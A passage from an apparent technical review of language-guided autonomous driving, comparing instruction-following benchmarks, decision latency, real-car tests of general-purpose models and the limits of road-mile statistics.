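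SimLingo's instruction-action pairs were meant to prevent this by matching one scene with several simulated futures, each with its own instruction. Renz and colleagues call the task Action Dreaming because the model plans the manoeuvre without carrying it out. The task can therefore include unsafe instructions, such as driving into a traffic cone. A marker in the prompt determines whether SimLingo should follow every instruction or reject unsafe ones.

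They trained the model on instructions in Town 12 and tested the first mode in Town 13. Each kind of instruction has its own rule for success. A lane change succeeds if the planned path ends closer to the instructed endpoint than to the expert's. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, moving just over 1.75 metres sideways would be enough, so this rule is much more lenient than Language2Drive's.

Success rose to 73.0 percent, compared with a version trained only on CARLA's standard commands. Renz and colleagues give that version's success as 28.2 percent in their text, but the five results in their table average 24.5:

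| Instruction | Success without the added training (%) |
|---|---|
| Speed up | 56.5 |
| Slow down | 22.6 |
| Reach a given speed | 19.4 |
| Change lane | 3.2 |
| Drive towards an object | 21.0 |

The gain is large, at about 45 or 48 points depending on which baseline is right. The 56.5 percent for speeding up also shows why single requests are misleading. Cars often speed up anyway, so a model can seem to obey that instruction without using it. It can't seem to obey a lane-change instruction this way, because it normally stays in its lane.

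Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, changed the model as well. Their model, LinkVLA, uses the same backbone as SimLingo but divides the ground ahead into 5,656 cells and treats each cell as a token, like a word. A path is then a sequence of tokens in the same vocabulary as the instruction. They also trained LinkVLA on the reverse task of writing the instruction that would produce a given path.

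| Version | Action Dreaming success (%) | Bench2Drive DS |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo baseline | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| With path tokens | 81.6 | 89.6 |
| With path tokens and faster two-step planning | 81.9 | 89.9 |
| With all of these and the reverse task | 87.2 | 91.0 |

The average includes a sixth instruction, to stop, on which path tokens raised success from 61 to almost 100 percent. Rounding could explain part of that gain, because cells ten metres ahead are about a metre long, and two planned points in the same cell imply a speed of zero even if the car is meant to keep moving. Without the stop instruction, average success still rises from 71.9 percent for the baseline to 85.1 percent for the full version.

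The reverse task, the part most closely tied to language, added 5.3 points to instruction following and 1.2 to the driving score, though the driving gain is small enough to be chance. The larger gain in driving came with the path tokens. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since Wang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, compared with 14 for SimLingo.

### Rewording, corrupting and contradicting the directions

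A model that uses language should also give the same response when a passenger says the same thing differently. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, tested this with LMDrive and BEVDriver, a similar driver with a language model. They used LangAuto, where the car gets its route as English directions. They kept each route and seed fixed, and changed the directions in four ways:

- **Reworded:** "Just up ahead, take a left" for a left turn
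- **Vague:** "Make a turn up ahead", without the direction
- **Corrupted:** typos and changes of capitals or punctuation
- **Contradictory:** "Ignore the navigation and turn right" where the route goes left

The table gives the driving scores on LangAuto's short routes (Tiny) and on its full set.

| Directions | LMDrive, Tiny | BEVDriver, Tiny | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
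| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Corrupted | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Contradictory | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

On the short routes, rewording the instruction lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points, mostly because it completed less of each route. On the full set, typos raised its score by more than 9 points. Typos shouldn't improve driving, so differences of that size may be partly chance, and so may the losses from rewording.

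The contradictory directions had the largest effect on the short routes, cutting both scores roughly in half. This is some evidence that the words influence where these drivers go, since a car that ignored all text would lose nothing. But a driving score is a flawed measure of obedience, because a car that follows the passenger's new order leaves the planned route and loses points. Vague directions have a similar problem, because "make a turn" doesn't specify which way.

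### Obedience and safe driving as separate abilities

A system can drive well without following spoken requests. TFv6 scores well above SimLingo on Bench2Drive, although it has no way to accept a request. Alpamayo 1.5 accepts requests but hardly changed its path in response to them, and it drove safely in all 60 of its reconstructed drives.

A model that follows language instructions doesn't necessarily drive safely either. A perfect score on Action Dreaming requires a model to plan collisions on request. Training SimLingo on Action Dreaming instructions greatly improved how well it followed them but made no clear difference to its driving score.

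Driving and following instructions can still improve together, as they did in LinkVLA, and a model that drives better should complete requested manoeuvres more easily. But a higher driving score doesn't show that passengers can direct the car, and a car that follows their instructions may not understand an unusual scene any better. In an edge case, a passenger can supply knowledge the car lacks only if the car reliably responds to the request.

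### Were the models tested fairly?

Several of the models in Language2Drive were never trained for this task. OneVL was trained on NAVSIM recordings and Qwen-Drive-1.0 on WOD-E2E. In CARLA they had to drive from simulated images, and added software converted their output into controls. Some requests were also unlike anything a passenger would say. One pair in the reconstructed scenes asked for 19.25 to 20.75 km/h and then for 21.25 to 22.75 km/h. A low score under these conditions is weak evidence that a model's design prevents it from learning to follow instructions.

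General knowledge of language was not enough in another test of a model without such training. In *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning*, Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer (2026) added passenger instructions to OpenEMMA, a planner that prompts a general vision-language model, and tested it on nuScenes recordings. They report a 98.7 percent cut in average displacement error (ADE), but nearly all of it came from about twenty scenes where the planner produced absurd plans. Excluding those scenes, the ADE was 2.88 metres with no instruction and 2.93 metres with an average one. People had written the instructions to fit the recorded drives, which should have made them especially helpful.

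Language2Drive is a fairer test of SimLingo, which was trained in CARLA, including on requests to change speed and lane. SimLingo still completed only 13.5 percent of the single actions and 12.5 percent of the lasting behaviours. Both of its successful CARLA pairs were at junctions, where the requests resemble the ordinary commands in its training. The new maps, the stricter rules and the need to control the car could all explain why these results are so far below its 73 percent on Action Dreaming.

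The test is fair for deciding whether passengers can direct one of these models today, since passengers won't limit themselves to phrases from the training data. To find out whether the models could learn to follow instructions, researchers would have to train them on matched requests in some of the new maps and test them in others. You et al. recommend such training but have not tried it on their benchmark.

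## Tests on real cars

A real car keeps moving while its software works out what to do next, whereas the CARLA simulator pauses until it receives each command. According to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), the CARLA Leaderboard has worked this way since version 1.0. Bench2Drive, Longest6 v2 and Fail2Drive run on software derived from the leaderboard's, so they also pause.

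### How far a car travels during one decision

*BLUE*, from Bosch, measured how long several driving systems took per frame in CARLA. The last column shows how far a car would travel in that time at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second.

| Driver | Uses a language model? | Time per frame (s) | Distance at 50 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticVLA | Yes | 3.42 | 48 |
| SimLingo | Yes | 1.40 | 19 |
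| HiP-AD | No | 0.80 | 11 |
| CriticVLA with a gate | Yes | 0.76 | 11 |
| BLUE (SimLingo with a gate) | Yes | 0.55 | 8 |

The car can keep following its last plan in the meantime, but that plan is out of date. If a pedestrian steps into the road just after the camera has captured a frame, SimLingo has to finish processing that frame and then process the next one, so the car could travel almost 39 metres before the pedestrian affects its plan.

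These times may include some of the simulator's own work, such as rendering camera images. That would help explain why HiP-AD, a fairly small network with six cameras, is so slow. Huang and colleagues measured only 0.52 seconds for a SimLingo decision, though perhaps on faster hardware. The car would still travel 7 metres in that time.

BLUE's decision times also vary widely around their average of 0.55 seconds. Its gate skips the text on most frames, but a frame with text takes about as long as it does in SimLingo. These slow frames tend to come in unbroken runs. An engineer who has to guarantee a stopping distance would need to plan for them, not for the average.

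### How delay changes a driving score

*SWIFT* tested how delayed commands affect driving on Bench2Drive. Its driver plans with a large video model that runs in the background and a small network that takes about 0.11 seconds per decision. Its published driving score is 80.3. In the delay tests, it scored 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 50.2 with half a second and 11.3 with one second.

The loss from a half-second delay is larger than the gap between SimLingo and the best system on the benchmark. SWIFT contains no language model, so SimLingo might lose more or less, and a system trained with delays would probably lose less. Still, the result is a good reason not to use a slow system's Bench2Drive score to predict how it would drive on a road.

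*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMDrive's seven-billion-parameter model needs about 0.09 seconds to produce a command, while the CARLA simulator requires one every 0.05 seconds. LMDrive's public software therefore runs the model on every second step and repeats the previous command in between.

The researchers left the language model unchanged and added a smaller network to do the steering. The language model updates its stored view of the scene every fourth step, while the small network combines that view with the current image at every step. They trained the small network with stored views of varying age to prepare it for deployment.

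| Driver on 32 short LangAuto routes | DS | Route completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| With the small network, every second step | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| With the small network, every step | 32.9 | 94.0 |

Most of the gain came from the new network and its training. New commands at every step helped the car get further and cut red-light violations by a third, but they did not raise the driving score. The car hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, compared with 3.2 for LMDrive, so reacting sooner did not make it safe. The middle row comes from a single run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

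In *AutoMoT*, reusing older scene understanding cut the time per step from 143 to 63 milliseconds. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* proposes a broader remedy, keeping CARLA's synchronous mode but counting the measured computing time in the simulation.

### General-purpose models in a Toyota Corolla

Researchers can't pause the world during a test on a real car, as they can in a simulator. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on driving a 2022 Toyota Corolla around a cone course in an empty parking lot. The models probably had little or no training specific to driving, so they had to rely largely on general abilities.

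The car had an aftermarket computer that carried out steering and speed commands. A model could request images from two forward-facing cameras, stop the car, or send a command with a steering level, a speed of up to 3.5 m/s and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The car kept carrying out the command while the model generated its next response. A new command replaced the old one, and the car braked if none arrived in time.

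The course was 127 metres long, with one left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends. It ended in a parking area marked with blue cones. A safety driver braked and ended the attempt if the car left the course or was about to hit something. Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation, and after each failure the researchers asked it to reflect on what had gone wrong.

Progress in the table is the furthest point along the course that the car reached while staying within 4 metres of the centre line. The last column gives the median time between a driving command and the model's previous action, such as requesting an image.

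| Model | Agent software | Attempt 1 (%) | Attempt 2 (%) | Attempt 3 (%) | Time to next command (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49 | 100 | – | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 9 | 10 | 45 | 22.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.4 |

Astra reached the finish area 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, on a course that a person could drive in less than a minute. The result is still notable because the model chose every steering and speed command itself.

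Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first corner, where the models misjudged which side of a diagonal row of cones the lane was on. Sol, for example, assumed that a cone's colour showed which edge of the lane it marked. The cones were visible in the images, so the error was in interpreting their layout.

The two failed attempts that got furthest had a different cause. On its first attempt, Astra sped up before it had lined up for a right turn, then gave the command to steer fully right too late. On its third attempt, Fable steered too gently into the same turn, using an image that was 20 seconds old. Such mistakes were hard to correct because the car's tightest turn had a radius of about 16 metres.

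Delay contributed to several of the failures. The car typically moved about 4 metres between the last image Astra received and its next command. Before Grok's final command on its second attempt, the car rolled 7.4 metres in 17 seconds. Fable usually let its commands run out and generated the next ones while the car stood still, but the steering wheel responded only once the car was rolling. Even Astra's median delay of 4.9 seconds would let a car travel 68 metres at 50 km/h.

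Astra improved on its second attempt by requesting speeds of no more than 0.8 m/s and requesting images 33 times, up from 13. Grok and Sol also described their mistakes fairly accurately but then repeated them. Grok planned to send each command before the previous one expired, but sent every one too late. Sol said it would ignore the cone colours, then drove straight ahead and failed in the same place. So a model's correct explanation of its mistake was weak evidence that its next attempt would go better.

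One model finished, but the ranking of the models is much less certain. Each model had only one independent trial, because later attempts built on earlier ones. The models also ran in different agent software, which affects their instructions and speed. The scores also depend on the scoring rule. If the car had to stay within 3 metres of the centre line, Astra's first attempt would score 17 percent instead of 49.

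The car didn't always follow the models' commands, either. On Sol's third attempt, the car reached 2.8 m/s when the command was 1 m/s. The prompt for every model also overstated how long a 90-degree turn takes at full steering and 1 m/s, giving about 60 seconds when about 25 would have been enough. Whether a model agreed to drive at all depended on how the researchers described the task.

There was no traffic, and the models did not drive a comparable ordinary course, so the test can't show how much worse they do in unusual scenes. It also can't distinguish between what the models learned from text and what they learned from images.

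### Letting the language model adjust the driving style

Cui and colleagues gave language models a much smaller role in their vehicle tests. In Talk2Drive, a passenger in a Lexus SUV might say "I'm really in a hurry now". GPT-4, running in the cloud, used the transcript, a description of the traffic and weather, and the passenger's earlier feedback to change the target speed and how far ahead the car looked when following its path. Conventional software drove the car and rejected settings outside safe limits.

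Seven people tried Talk2Drive in a parking lot and on a highway and an intersection at a proving ground. They could take over whenever they were unhappy with the car's response. Compared with a system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate", Talk2Drive reduced takeovers by 56 to 100 percent, depending on the place and how direct the command was. The highest takeover rate fell from 0.77 to 0.31.

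Those takeovers measure satisfaction more than safety, since a car can please a hurried passenger by driving too close to others. When the car was expected not to yield at the intersection, the average time to collision was between 0.89 and 1.04 seconds with Talk2Drive and 1.14 seconds with human drivers. Cui and colleagues treat anything below 1.5 seconds as unsafe.

In a second experiment, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters ran on the car itself. It used a camera image and a spoken instruction to set the parameters of the steering and acceleration controllers. If seven people each gave five instructions in each of three scenarios, the published takeover rates fit 24 takeovers in 105 trips with the controllers' default settings and 7 in 105 with the model. The difference is large, but as in Baumann and colleagues' tests, the controller without a language model had no way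 to respond to the instructions.

This experiment also shows why it is hard to put a more capable model in the car. Cui and colleagues measured how often a model chose more cautious settings in bad weather than in clear. For acceleration, the on-board model scored 60.9 out of 100, barely above the 60 given to the fixed settings. GPT-4o scored 71.3 but took 5.8 seconds to answer, compared with 2.0 seconds for the on-board model.

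A third set of tests used much smaller models, which generate the parts of an answer in parallel instead of one word at a time. One model chose parking spaces from requests such as "Find a spot near the exit" and succeeded on 95 percent of 300 new instructions, with a delay of 0.18 seconds. Another carried out short driving instructions over about 30 metres and succeeded on 86 percent of them, with a delay of 0.32 seconds. The models had trained on about 3,000 examples of each task, so the tests measure how well they handled new wording for familiar tasks.

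All these drives consisted of ordinary manoeuvres such as overtaking, turning and parking, so they provide no evidence that a language model helps in an edge case. Cui and colleagues don't propose using one in an emergency. GPT-4 took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to respond, which they consider acceptable for a request to drive more gently but entirely unsuitable for emergency braking.

### Why road miles are a weak test of rare events

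Suppose a car fails a certain kind of trial with probability *p*. If the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95 percent confidence, we set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A car that completes 300 left turns without a failure therefore probably fails on fewer than 1 in 100 left turns.

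Suppose a car meets a fully blocked road once in 100,000 kilometres and drives a million kilometres without any failure. Its overall failure rate is probably below 3 per million kilometres, which is useful evidence about ordinary driving. But it has met only about ten of these roads, so the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26 percent on its failure rate at blocked roads. Bringing that limit down to 1 percent would take about 300 blocked roads without a failure, or 30 million kilometres of driving.

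Testers can stage 300 blocked roads on a track or in a simulator much faster than they would encounter them in road driving. But they can stage only events they have thought of, so these tests leave out the unexpected events that happen on the road.

Real trials are also less independent than the formula assumes. Cars in a fleet share software, so if one misreads a road closure, others will probably misread it too. Miles driven before a software update are weaker evidence about the new version. Miles in one setting are weak evidence about another, so a good record on city streets doesn't set an upper bound on the failure rate on freeways.

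### Waymo's record and its freeway suspension

Waymo has a far larger driverless record than any experiment described here. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is Waymo's own analysis, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference over so many miles.

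On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

The two facts are compatible because an injury-crash rate is an average dominated by common situations, and a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone doesn't change it. The closure is more like the altered construction sites in Fail2Drive.

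Neither fact shows whether a language model helps Waymo's cars. The crash record reflects the whole system, including the LiDAR, radar, maps and safety checks, and the slower vision-language model described in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* is only one part of it. The construction incident can't be blamed on that model without evidence of what it output at the time and whether that output affected the car's path.

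### Road results for vision-language-action models

Some companies have also tested VLAs on public roads. Wayve did so in 2024 with LINGO-2, a VLA trained on driving data, according to Ramabadran and colleagues. Such a test shows that the system can drive under the test conditions. Calculating a failure rate would also require the distance driven, the number of times a person intervened and the rule for counting an intervention.

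NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in tests on a vehicle. A car moving at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 metres in that time, so a VLA doesn't have to be as slow as SimLingo. The paper also reports successful driving in a city, but this result doesn't measure how often the system would fail over a longer distance.

To measure how the language component affects the failure rate on the road, a company would need two fleets with the same cars, routes and software, except for that component. A low failure rate in a single fleet could have other causes. If serious failures happened once per million miles without the component and half as often with it, each fleet would have to drive about 47 million miles for the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

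A cheaper option is a comparison like the one Seo and Joa ran with Alpamayo 1.5 on reconstructions of real drives. It would test a real car's abilities only if it also included the car's actual computing delay.
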